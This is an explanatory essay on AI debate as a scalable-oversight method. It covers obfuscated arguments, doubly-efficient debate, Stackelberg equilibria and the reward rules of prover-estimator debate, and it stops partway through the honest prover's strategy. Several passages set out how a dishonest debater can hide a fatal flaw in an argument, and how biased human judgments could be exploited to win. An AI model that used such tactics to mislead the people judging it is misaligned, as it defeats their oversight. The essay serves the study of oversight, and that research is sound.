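# Stackelberg equilibria in AI debate: why the prover commits first, and what an approximate equilibrium guarantees

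## Background: debate as a way to train AI systems

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge weaker than either of them picks a winner. The verdict determines the reward used to train both systems. The judge is usually a person or a model that imitates one. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for the supervisor to check.

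Prover-estimator debate is a recent version of the method. It addresses problems with earlier versions, which either failed against a certain kind of dishonest argument or took too much computation to run. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) model it as a game in which one debater fixes its strategy first and the other responds. They prove that, under certain conditions, the debater who goes first will answer almost every question correctly if both play well enough.

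In much of today's AI training, a system produces an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works for sums with known results and code that has to pass tests. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the harder case of an AI system that carries out a whole social science research project. Good research has to meet requirements that nobody wrote into the instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and reporting only the most surprising. An expert who reads the finished paper might never notice if the system had done this. If the judge rewards whatever looks right, training will produce work that looks right but isn't necessarily right.

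### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to find faults in the first system's answers. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. After training, nobody has to hold the debate, because its purpose was to produce a system whose first answer is good.

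Debate depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate," that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. The first debater, customarily called Alice, says Alaska, and the second, Bob, says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this single line of argument, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali. If both debaters chose their strongest reply at each turn, the way the line ends is evidence about all the lines they left out. A novice can tell who won a game of Go between two experts for much the same reason.

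The proposal came with a theorem about how much debate helps a judge limited to quick calculations. Alone, such a judge can confirm only answers that come with a short checkable proof. When perfect players debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a far larger class that contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem puts no limit on how much computing the debaters do, an assumption that caused problems later.

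It also included a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. These debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment is evidence about near-perfect play but doesn't show whether training would produce it.

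Later experiments used language models as debaters, with both people and models as judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the good results come from set-ups in which the judge cannot see reference material that the debaters have. The objection is fair, because debate is meant to help a judge who has all the material but can't follow the reasoning, which is a different problem from lacking a document.

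### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

The PSPACE theorem depends on recursive debate. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a debate about a large software change might go. The reviewing debater claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

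In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some huge number *x*. She states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half and states its counts in the same way. Eventually the disputed range contains a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of about a trillion numbers, this takes 40 halvings (own calculation: 2^40 is roughly 1.1 trillion), and the judge only has to do some addition and test one number.

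Any such argument has a width *q*, the number of subclaims in each split, and a depth *d*, the number of successive splits. Fully expanded, it has *q^d* pieces at the bottom. The debate saves so much work because it visits only one of them.

But to name the wrong half, Bob must work out how many primes each half contains. A debater with unlimited computing power can always do this, though a real model often can't.

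### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported what happened when people played the game. They ran debates with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, and patched one loophole after another. One they could not patch. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error in it that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew that the conclusion was false. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. (An honest debater, in this literature, is simply one that gives correct answers. The word implies nothing about motives.)

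The standard illustration uses factoring. Take a number *x* that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast procedure, the Miller-Rabin test, shows that *x* is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. The test does not reveal what the factors are, and nobody knows a fast way to find them; much of modern cryptography depends on this. Now suppose that Alice claims *x* is prime:

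1. Alice divides the candidate factors into *q* intervals and claims, of each, that it contains no factor of *x*.
2. Bob runs the fast test and learns that *x* is composite. So at least one of the claims is false.
3. Bob has to choose one interval to dispute, and has no idea which. At most two of them contain a factor.
4. Alice splits the chosen interval into *q* smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.

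Bob can do little better than guess. If Bob picks at random each time, the chance that the debate ends on an interval containing a factor is at most 2 in *q^d* (own calculation). With ten intervals per split and six splits, that is two in a million, even assuming in Bob's favor that the judge could check the last interval. Alice wins even though both debaters know that the argument is wrong and neither knows where the false claim is.

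Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is hard, so a failure to find one proves very little. They worried about ordinary arguments, where no such warning sign is visible. In their recipe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater has collected many useful false claims, none of which looks suspicious.

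A judge who refused to trust any long argument in which every step has to hold would also reject many honest arguments. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated chain of steps that one debater says is sound and the other says probably has a flaw somewhere, and nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be fine. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual small claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably asking too much.

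### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes the problem by giving up recursion. In the simplest form of its protocol, the first debater writes out the entire argument, down to steps that a person could check. The second debater points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Obfuscation no longer works because every step is written out and is small enough to check, so an honest opponent can find a false one by reading through the argument. In the factoring example, Alice would have to write out a check for every candidate factor, and for numbers of the size that cryptographers use, no computer could write that much. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing than it would take to solve the problem without a debate, and the judge answers a fixed number of questions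 regardless of the argument's length. These guarantees hold even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" refers to the modest demands on both the honest debater and the judge.

The drawback is how much the debater must write. For the software change, the coding debater would have to supply documentation that already answers every plausible criticism of any part of the code. For an argument of width *q* = 10 and depth *d* = 6, the debater must write out a million bottom-level pieces, whereas a recursive debate would involve 60 subclaims (own calculation). The amount of writing grows as *q^d*, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases.

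A model may also be able to answer a question quickly for reasons that no person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post to the 2024 paper, gives the example of a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model might reach the answer in a few steps, while a version that a person could check is about as long as the whole training set. In that case, it isn't much use to guarantee that the debate takes no more work than writing the checkable version.

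Recursion takes little computation but is open to obfuscation, and the full transcripts that would avoid this are often too long to write. Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the short path of recursion while having one debater assign probabilities to the other's subclaims.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

To judge whether any of these protocols works, researchers model it as a mathematical game. A strategy is a player's complete rule for what to say in every possible situation. A trained model's strategy is its policy, the way it responds to any input. A payoff is a player's reward, averaged over questions and any randomness in the rules. Debate is normally a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so it is enough to specify Alice's payoffs.

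In a toy version with made-up numbers, Alice can answer correctly or incorrectly, and Bob can check her argument carefully or invent an objection without checking.

| Alice's payoff (Bob's is the negative) | Bob checks | Bob invents an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers correctly | 1 | 2 |
| Alice answers wrongly | −2 | 3 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the other's fixed strategy. Alice's best response is a wrong answer if Bob invents objections (3 rather than 2) and a correct answer if he checks (1 rather than −2). Checking is Bob's best response to either answer. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game in this table has only one, in which Alice answers correctly and Bob checks.

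If Alice uses an obfuscated argument, Bob checks it and finds nothing, so the −2 in the table becomes, say, 2. Alice now earns more from a wrong answer whatever Bob does (2 against 1, or 3 against 2), so she answers wrongly in the only equilibrium. The rules and the judge are the same, and only what Bob can work out has changed. This is why it matters that "available" in the definition of a best response means available to a player with limited computing power.

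The designer of a debate protocol chooses the rules and rewards, but not the debaters' strategies. Training adjusts each model towards whatever earns more against the current opponent. This adjustment stops only at an equilibrium, where neither debater has a better strategy within reach. Because nobody can be sure which equilibrium training will end up in, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if *every* equilibrium of its game has the first debater answering almost all questions correctly.

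This way of judging a protocol assumes a lot about training, because a winning strategy for the honest side may exist even if no training process can find it. Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that no practical system can play perfectly, and that what matters is how debaters behave when they are close to perfect play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, complain that theorists have mostly analysed the finished game and ignored how debaters learn to play it.

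In a Nash equilibrium, neither player goes first, and each player's strategy only has to be a best response to the strategy the other is actually using. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns a different kind of equilibrium, in which one debater commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing their own.

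## Committing first: the leader-follower model

A Stackelberg game has two players, a leader and a follower. The leader fixes a strategy and can't change it afterwards. The follower learns that strategy and then chooses its own. Both players know the order from the start.

Let L(x, y) be the leader's payoff and F(x, y) the follower's when the leader plays x and the follower plays y. The way to solve the game is to work backwards:

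1. For each strategy x that the leader could fix, find the follower's best responses, meaning every y that makes F(x, y) as large as possible.
2. Assume that the follower will play one of these best responses, whatever x turns out to be.
3. Find the x that makes L(x, y) as large as possible under that assumption.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader strategy from step 3 together with the follower's best response to it. In this exact version, both players reach their optimum. Approximate equilibria build on the same definition but allow small shortfalls. If the follower has several best responses, it is usually assumed to pick the one the leader prefers.

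The leader chooses a strategy by considering how the follower would respond to each one the leader could commit to. So, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the leader's strategy doesn't have to be a best response to the follower's.

### A market with two firms

The model is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in a 1934 book on market structure. He built on Antoine Cournot's 1838 model, in which two owners of mineral springs decide at the same time how much water to sell.

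Suppose that two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Firm 1 makes a quantity q1 and firm 2 makes q2, and the market price is 12 − q1 − q2, so the more they make, the less each unit earns. (These quantities have nothing to do with the width q of a debate.)

Suppose the firms choose at the same time. Firm 1 earns q1 × (12 − q1 − q2), which for any q2 is largest when q1 = (12 − q2)/2. Firm 2 faces the same problem, and the quantities are best responses to each other only when both are 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

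If firm 1 goes first, it knows that firm 2 will answer any q1 with (12 − q1)/2. Firm 1's profit is then q1 × (12 − q1)/2, which is largest at q1 = 6. Firm 2 responds with 3, and the price is 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9.

The leader gains because it can't take its decision back. Once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 would prefer to have made 4.5, which would have earned it 20.25 (own calculation). But if firm 2 expected firm 1 to cut back, firm 2 would make more than 3 units, and firm 1 would lose its advantage.

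Firm 2 could threaten to make 4 units whatever firm 1 does. If firm 1 believed the threat, its best reply would be to make 4 units as well. But firm 2 has no reason to carry out the threat, because once firm 1 has made 6 units, firm 2 earns 8 by making 4 units and 9 by making 3. The Stackelberg equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the follower to play a best response to whatever the leader did.

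The economist Thomas Schelling later argued that a commitment works only if it is irreversible and the leader communicates it reliably to the rival (summarised in Huck and Müller, 1998, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*).

### Committing to a mixture

A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. A pure strategy involves no randomness. The following game resembles one that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used in 2006. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

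| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player plays Up, because Up gives 1 more than Down in either column. The column player expects this and plays Left, so the row player gets 2.

If the row player can commit, Down is the better choice, because the column player's best response is Right and the row player gets 3. The row player gives up the row with the higher payoff in every column, but this gives the column player a reason to choose the column the row player prefers.

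The row player can do even better by committing to a mixture. Suppose the row player commits to playing Up with probability p. The column player then expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so prefers Right as long as p is below one half. While the column player plays Right, the row player earns 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, which rises to 3.5 when p reaches one half.

When the leader plays Up exactly half the time, though, the column player is indifferent between the two columns. The leader gets 3.5 if the column player picks Right but only 1.5 if the column player picks Left. A cautious leader would play Up 49% of the time, which makes Right strictly better for the column player and still earns the leader 3.49. But 49.9% would earn more, and 49.99% more still, so without the convention that ties are broken in the leader's favor, there would be no best commitment.

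The same reasoning works in general. For each of the follower's options, the leader considers only the mixtures to which that option is a best response, and finds the one with the highest payoff for the leader. It then commits to the best of these mixtures. In the game above, Left is a best response when p is at least one half, and the leader's highest payoff there is 2. The highest payoff with Right is 3.5, so the leader chooses the best mixture for Right. Finding the best mixture for each option is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, place Conitzer and Sandholm's paper at the start of this line of research, and extend it to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome.

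The model assumes that the follower knows the leader's probabilities. The usual justification comes from security, where a defender decides how often to patrol each of several targets and an attacker picks one to attack. According to Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, researchers let the defender commit to a mixed strategy because the attacker can watch the patrols repeatedly and learn how often each one happens before acting. If the attacker couldn't watch, he writes, a Nash equilibrium would arguably be the more natural model. His paper deals with cases where the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's behavior.

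### Zero-sum games and the best worst case

Leadership is simpler in a zero-sum game such as debate. If the leader fixes x, the follower will choose the y that makes the leader's payoff as small as possible, so the leader should pick the x for which that smallest payoff is largest:

leader's value = max over x of (min over y of L(x, y))

This is the maximin, or the best worst case. Ties no longer matter, because two responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

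In the earlier toy debate, Alice answers correctly or wrongly, and Bob either checks or invents an objection. If Alice commits first to a correct answer, her worst payoff is 1. If she commits to a wrong answer, it is −2. Her maximin strategy is therefore to answer correctly, which guarantees her 1. If Bob commits first, he will choose to check, which also limits Alice to 1, so it makes no difference who leads in this game.

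Committing first to a pure strategy hurts the leader in matching pennies. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Bob wins 1 from Alice if the choices match, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if they differ. If Alice commits first, Bob matches her choice and she loses 1, whether she chose heads or tails. She would win 1 if Bob had to commit first.

The handicap disappears if Alice can commit to a mixture. If Bob knows that she will play heads 70% of the time, he plays heads, and she loses 0.4 per game on average. In general, if she plays heads with probability p, her average payoff is −|2p − 1|, which reaches zero when p is one half. Bob then knows her strategy but can't exploit it, because he doesn't know which side she will play. Her average payoff is also zero in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

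John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens. His minimax theorem covers every zero-sum game in which each player has a finite number of options and can mix them freely. It states that

max over x of (min over y of L(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of L(x, y))

The left side is what a player gets by committing first, and the right side is what the same player gets if the opponent commits first. The left side can't be larger, because for any x and y, the worst result of playing x is no better than L(x, y), and the best result available against y is no worse than L(x, y). So going first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game. It is harder to prove that, with mixtures, going first is never a disadvantage either. Both sides then equal the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

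A Stackelberg equilibrium can have the same payoffs as a Nash equilibrium but different strategies. If Alice commits to a fair coin, playing heads every time is a best response for Bob, because every strategy is. These two strategies form a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because Alice would switch to tails if she could. A Stackelberg equilibrium can therefore determine the leader's payoff without determining the follower's strategy.

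The theorem also assumes that every mixture of policies is available. A model of limited size may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies even if it could learn either one. The order can then matter again, so a debate's designer has to consider which debater should lead.

Outside zero-sum games, a leader with mixed strategies can do better by committing first, as the two-by-two game showed. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that this kind of leadership is advantageous in general, in the sense that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as that player's Nash payoffs. The result compares sets because ties can leave the leader with a range of possible payoffs.

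If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader can guarantee at least its payoff in any Nash equilibrium by committing to its strategy from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is by definition a best response to that commitment. Some other commitment may give the leader a higher payoff. This argument fails when only pure strategies are allowed, because the leader's equilibrium strategy may be mixed, as it is in matching pennies.

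Von Stengel and Zamir's result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a trusted mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by disobeying. The leader can find the recommendation to the follower for which the leader's own average payoff is highest, then commit to the mixture of its own moves that accompanies that recommendation. The follower is still willing to obey, because it faces the same mixture as when the mediator made that recommendation.

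The follower can end up worse off when the leader commits first. In the two-by-two game, the column player gets 1 in the Nash equilibrium but only 0.5 when the row player commits to the half-half mixture.

### Speaking first and committing first

The leader in a Stackelberg game is the player who commits to a strategy first. A strategy specifies how the player would reply to anything the other might say, so committing first is different from speaking first in a conversation.

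In chess, a player can commit to a strategy first without making the first move. Suppose somebody publishes the full code of a program that plays Black, and a rival spends a month studying it and writing a program to beat it. The Black program is the leader, even though White moves first. The rival knows how it will answer every opening. If the Black program sometimes chooses between moves at random, the rival knows the probabilities but doesn't see the choice until the game.

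In prover-estimator debate, the prover speaks first, by answering the question and splitting the answer into subclaims, and also commits first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the equilibrium "A-leading", after Alice, their name for the prover. The commitment covers the prover's later moves too. The prover picks which subclaim to pursue after the estimator has assigned its probabilities, but it fixes the rule for picking before the estimator chooses a strategy. The estimator can therefore prepare for the prover's later choices as well as its first answer.

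The two orders also differ in what the second player knows. A debater who speaks second hears one answer to one question, while a follower knows what the leader would do on every question, including the mistakes it tends to make and how it defends them.

### When the follower sees the commitment imperfectly

So far the follower has known the leader's strategy exactly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover's advantage disappears if the follower has even a small chance of seeing the leader's choice incorrectly.

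Bagwell's example has the same incentives as the two-by-two game above. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives its payoffs. Bagwell's leader gets 2 more than the row player in every cell, and the follower's payoffs are higher by amounts that don't depend on the follower's choice (own comparison). So the argument carries over to Up and Down. The leader here picks a single row, and the follower sees the correct row 99% of the time.

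Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the leader always plays Down. The follower knows this, so if the signal ever shows Up, the follower concludes that the signal is wrong and plays Right anyway. The leader can then switch to Up and collect 4 instead of 3, so this is not an equilibrium after all. There is an equilibrium in which the leader always plays Up and the follower plays Left whatever the signal shows, but the leader again earns only 2. The argument holds however small the chance of a misreading is, even if it is one in a million.

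In their reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that the result depends on ignoring mixed strategies. With mixtures, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, close to the Stackelberg one when the error is small. Huck and Müller give formulas for it, and with a 1% error they work out as follows (own calculation):

- The leader plays Down 99% of the time and Up 1% of the time.
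- If the signal shows Down, the follower plays Right.
- If the signal shows Up, the follower plays Right about 49% of the time and Left otherwise.

A signal of Up is now equally likely to be a real Up or a misread Down, so the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. The 49% is the figure that makes the leader indifferent between Up and Down. The leader earns about 2.99, almost all of the 3 that a perfectly visible commitment to Down would bring. With a 10% error it still earns about 2.88. Turocy computed that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time. (It also exists if the signal is right at most a quarter of the time, since a signal that is usually wrong is just as informative.)

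It is still unclear which equilibrium people would play. Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria to argue for the one close to Stackelberg. Bagwell's equilibrium has the advantage that each player loses by deviating from it. At the mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between some of its options, so the payoffs give neither player a reason to keep the probabilities exactly right.

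Huck and Müller tested this on 120 economics undergraduates at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a game with the same structure and error rates of 0%, 1% and 10%. Each group had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds against changing opponents. With a 1% error, the number of leaders choosing the equivalent of Down rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With a 10% error, it rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's prediction looked plausible in the first round of the noisier game but became less accurate as the players gained experience. The groups were small and played few rounds, but the choices clearly moved toward van Damme and Hurkens' prediction. Oddly, leaders whose choices were perfectly visible ended up using their advantage less, with 14 of 20 choosing it in the last round, which Huck and Müller suspect was due to boredom.

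How far the reply extends depends on the game. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to many leaders and followers. They found that if the payoffs contain no coincidental ties and errors are small, at least one of the outcomes possible without errors always approximately survives.

*The Fragility of Commitment* gives a less encouraging result when the follower can see the leader's action perfectly but has to pay a little to look. In many standard games, including Stackelberg's duopoly, the payoffs then fall back to what they would be if the follower couldn't look at all. In the duopoly with price 12 − q1 − q2 (own calculation), the leader has a single best quantity however likely the follower is to look, so it has no reason to randomise. The follower can work out that quantity without paying, so it never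 looks. The two firms are then effectively choosing at the same time, and each earns 16.

In the two-by-two game, the leader can avoid this. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01. In one equilibrium, the leader plays Up 1% of the time, which makes looking worthwhile, the follower looks half the time, and the leader still earns 3 (own calculation). *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value in the other games if the players are imperfectly rational, as real players usually are.

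In a zero-sum game, a follower's errors in observing the leader's strategy can't hurt a leader who plays its maximin strategy. That strategy secures at least the maximin value against every response, including one based on a misreading of the leader's strategy. Errors can even help a leader who plays badly. If Alice commits to heads in matching pennies and Bob misreads her choice 10% of the time, she loses 0.8 per game on average instead of 1 (own calculation). In debate, an estimator that misjudges the prover's strategy therefore can't reduce what an honest prover can secure, but it may let a dishonest prover earn more than it should.

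## The rules of the debate and the reward an honest prover can secure

How much an honest prover can secure depends on the debate's reward rules. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, argues for her answer, while Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, rather than defending an opposing answer. Apart from a small opening reward, Alice earns a reward only when she correctly predicts which way Bob's probabilities are wrong. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

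The rules below come from the July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which corrected a mistake in the June 2025 version.

### How a question splits into subclaims

Every question in the model has a yes-or-no answer, and so does each of the *q* subclaims in a split. A fast program, called the combining rule, computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims.

For example, the claim that a computer program ran correctly for about a million steps splits into two subclaims, one for each half of the run. The combining rule is "and", so the whole run was correct only if both halves were. After 20 rounds of splitting, each claim concerns a single step (own calculation: 2^20 is about 1.05 million).

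Other questions need different combining rules. To find out whether most published studies support a drug, Alice could make one subclaim for each study, and the combining rule would be a majority vote.

### The opening

Before the debate, the designer sets a number ρ (rho), which is at least 1. It limits how fragile Alice's arguments may be, in a sense defined below. All the rewards depend on r = 1/ρ. The rounds count down from *d* to 0, and the debate opens as follows:

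1. Alice answers yes or no.
2. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
3. The protocol draws a random answer, which is yes with the probability Bob stated. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she gets r^(d+1). If not, she gets nothing.

If Alice says yes and Bob says 80%, Alice gets 0.8 × r^(d+1) on average. So the opening rewards Alice for agreeing with Bob. This would reward the truth poorly if Bob could give any probability without consequence, but when Alice is honest, the later rounds penalize him for starting with a wrong one.

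### One round of the debate

Each round begins with a current claim and Bob's probability for it. In the first round, round *d*, the current claim is the original question. Round *k* then goes like this, for every *k* down to 1:

1. Alice says that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0).
2. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the answers, meaning a probability for every possible combination of yes and no.
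4. The protocol draws one combination from this distribution and applies the combining rule to it. The result is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
5. Alice gets r^k × (her +1, −1 or 0) × (the result − Bob's earlier probability).
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim of the next round. Bob's probability for it is the one that his joint distribution implies.

The reward in step 5 depends on whether Bob is consistent. Suppose Bob gave the current claim 60%, Alice says this is too low, and Bob's distribution over the subclaims then implies 90%. Nine times in ten the draw comes out "yes" and Alice gains 0.4 × r^k. One time in ten it comes out "no" and she loses 0.6 × r^k. On average she gains 0.3 × r^k, which is the gap between 90% and 60% multiplied by r^k. If Bob's new distribution had implied 40%, she would have lost 0.2 × r^k on average.

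Alice has to name the direction before she sees Bob's new probabilities. To profit, she has to predict how his estimate will change once he has thought about the subclaims. If she flips a coin to choose between "too low" and "too high", she earns nothing on average.

The formula suits a proof better than a real debate, where no program can combine subclaims about, say, the quality of a research plan. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the protocol in plain language and has the judge decide instead whether Bob's new estimates fit his old one.

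Bob has to give a joint distribution because separate probabilities don't determine how likely the subclaims are to be true together. If Bob thinks that each of two subclaims has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that both are true could be anything from 0% to 50%. It is 0% if he thinks that exactly one of them is true but doesn't know which. The number of combinations doubles with every extra subclaim, reaching 1,024 for ten subclaims, so the theory assumes that *q* is small.

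### The human check

In round 0, the current claim is about a piece of evidence that a person can judge. Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She must then supply the evidence itself, such as a single line of the computation, without being shown anything from the debate so far. If she knew how the debate had gone, she could invent evidence to suit whichever claim had come up. Because she doesn't know, her possible answers must form one fixed body of evidence.

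The human judge decides whether the claim holds. Alice's reward is her +1, −1 or 0 multiplied by the difference between the verdict (1 or 0) and Bob's probability. This round's weight is r^0 = 1, the largest of any round when ρ is above 1. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, the weights are 1/16 for the opening, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 for the three splits, and 1 for the human check.

The human judge supplies the only outside facts in the debate, so the protocol can't correct the judge's own biases. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. He expected Alice to win by steering the debate towards points where people's judgments contradict each other, because Bob would then have to disagree either with the judge or with himself. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He sees debate as a fast way to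 evaluate a huge tree of human judgments, so if biased judgments make the full tree unsafe, the problem arises before anyone trains a debater.

### Provability

The guarantee for an honest prover has two conditions, and provability is the simpler one. A question is provable if a single strategy available to Alice correctly answers the question, every subclaim that can come up, and every request for evidence at the bottom of the debate. Provability therefore roughly means that Alice knows what she's talking about at every level.

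Alice can know the answer to a question without being able to prove it with a particular argument. In the factoring example, she can quickly find out that a number is composite, but she can't say which interval contains a factor. The question therefore isn't provable with an argument that goes through the intervals one by one. If her argument instead goes through the steps of the fast test for compositeness, she can check every step by running the test.

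Provability matters only for the honest prover's guarantee. A dishonest Alice can choose subclaims that neither debater can answer, and the limit on her reward must hold even then. The next section derives that limit.

### Stability

The other condition limits how errors spread. Suppose that Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most *e*. (If a subclaim is true and Bob gives it 90%, he is off by 0.1.) These probabilities imply some probability for the main claim, which will also be off. The split is ρ-stable if the error for the main claim is never more than ρ × *e*, whatever joint distribution Bob chooses.

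A smaller ρ is better, but ρ is at least 1 for any split whose result depends on the subclaims (the lower limit is our own calculation, as is the upper limit). Any such split has a set of subclaims that changes the result when all of them flip together. Bob can give a probability *e* that he has this whole set wrong at once. Each subclaim is then off by at most *e*, and the main claim is off by exactly *e*.

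The upper limit is *q*. The combining rule can give a wrong result only if at least one subclaim is wrong, and the chance of this is at most *q* × *e*.

Some splits reach this limit. Suppose a claim is true exactly when all *q* of its subclaims are true, and they all are. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This implies that the main claim is certainly false, so his error grows from 1/*q* on each subclaim to 1 on the main claim, and ρ = *q*.

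If the main claim is false, however, it looks true only if Bob is wrong about every false subclaim at once, so his error on the main claim can't exceed his error on any one of those subclaims. This gives ρ = 1 (own calculation). Defending a long chain of correct steps is therefore harder than showing that a chain contains a wrong step. This doesn't help Alice much, though, because the condition has to hold at every claim the debate might visit, including the true ones.

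Majority votes are much more robust. Suppose 8 of 12 studies support a drug, and the main claim is that more than half do. To make the claim look false, Bob has to misreport at least two of the eight supporting studies. If he misreports two of them at random, he is off by 1/4 on each supporting study and by 1 on the main claim, so ρ is at least 4. It can't be higher, because if Bob is off by at most *e* on each study, the expected number of supporting studies he misreports is at most 8*e*, so the chance that he misreports two or more is at most 4*e*.

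Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the same value whenever two thirds of the studies are in favor, whether there are 12 of them or 12,000. In general, if a share *s* of the evidence is in favor, ρ is *s* divided by (*s* − 1/2), which gives the following values (own calculation):

| Share of the evidence in favor | ρ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 67% | 4 |
| 55% | 11 |
| 51% | 51 |

Extra studies with the same split of opinion don't help. How fragile a majority vote is depends on how far the evidence is from an even split, and near an even split the vote is nearly as fragile as a chain.

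The smallest ρ for which a split is stable equals its fractional block sensitivity, a measure already studied in the theory of yes-or-no functions. Computing it starts with every group of subclaims that would change the result if the whole group flipped. Each group gets a weight, and the weights of the groups containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. The largest possible total weight is ρ. In the chain of *q* true subclaims, every single subclaim is such a group and can have weight 1, so the total is *q*. Finding the largest total is a linear program, so a computer can find ρ for a small split if it knows the correct answers.

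### Why an honest prover gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

Researchers call a protocol complete if an honest prover can secure a good reward. The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 states that if a question is provable and Alice's argument for it is ρ-stable throughout, then Alice has a strategy with an expected reward of at least

G = 1/ρ^(d+1)

against every possible Bob, including one with unlimited computing power. The average here is over the protocol's random draws.

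The two conditions don't have to hold for every question. If each fails on at most 1% of questions, the guarantee still covers at least 98% of them. But a single strategy for Alice has to meet both conditions. It isn't enough for a stable argument to exist if she can answer only the subclaims of a different, unstable one.

Her strategy is simple:

- She answers the question correctly and splits claims according to the argument that she knows.
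- She says "too low" if the current claim is true and "too high" if it is false.
- She picks the subclaim for which Bob's probability is furthest from the truth.

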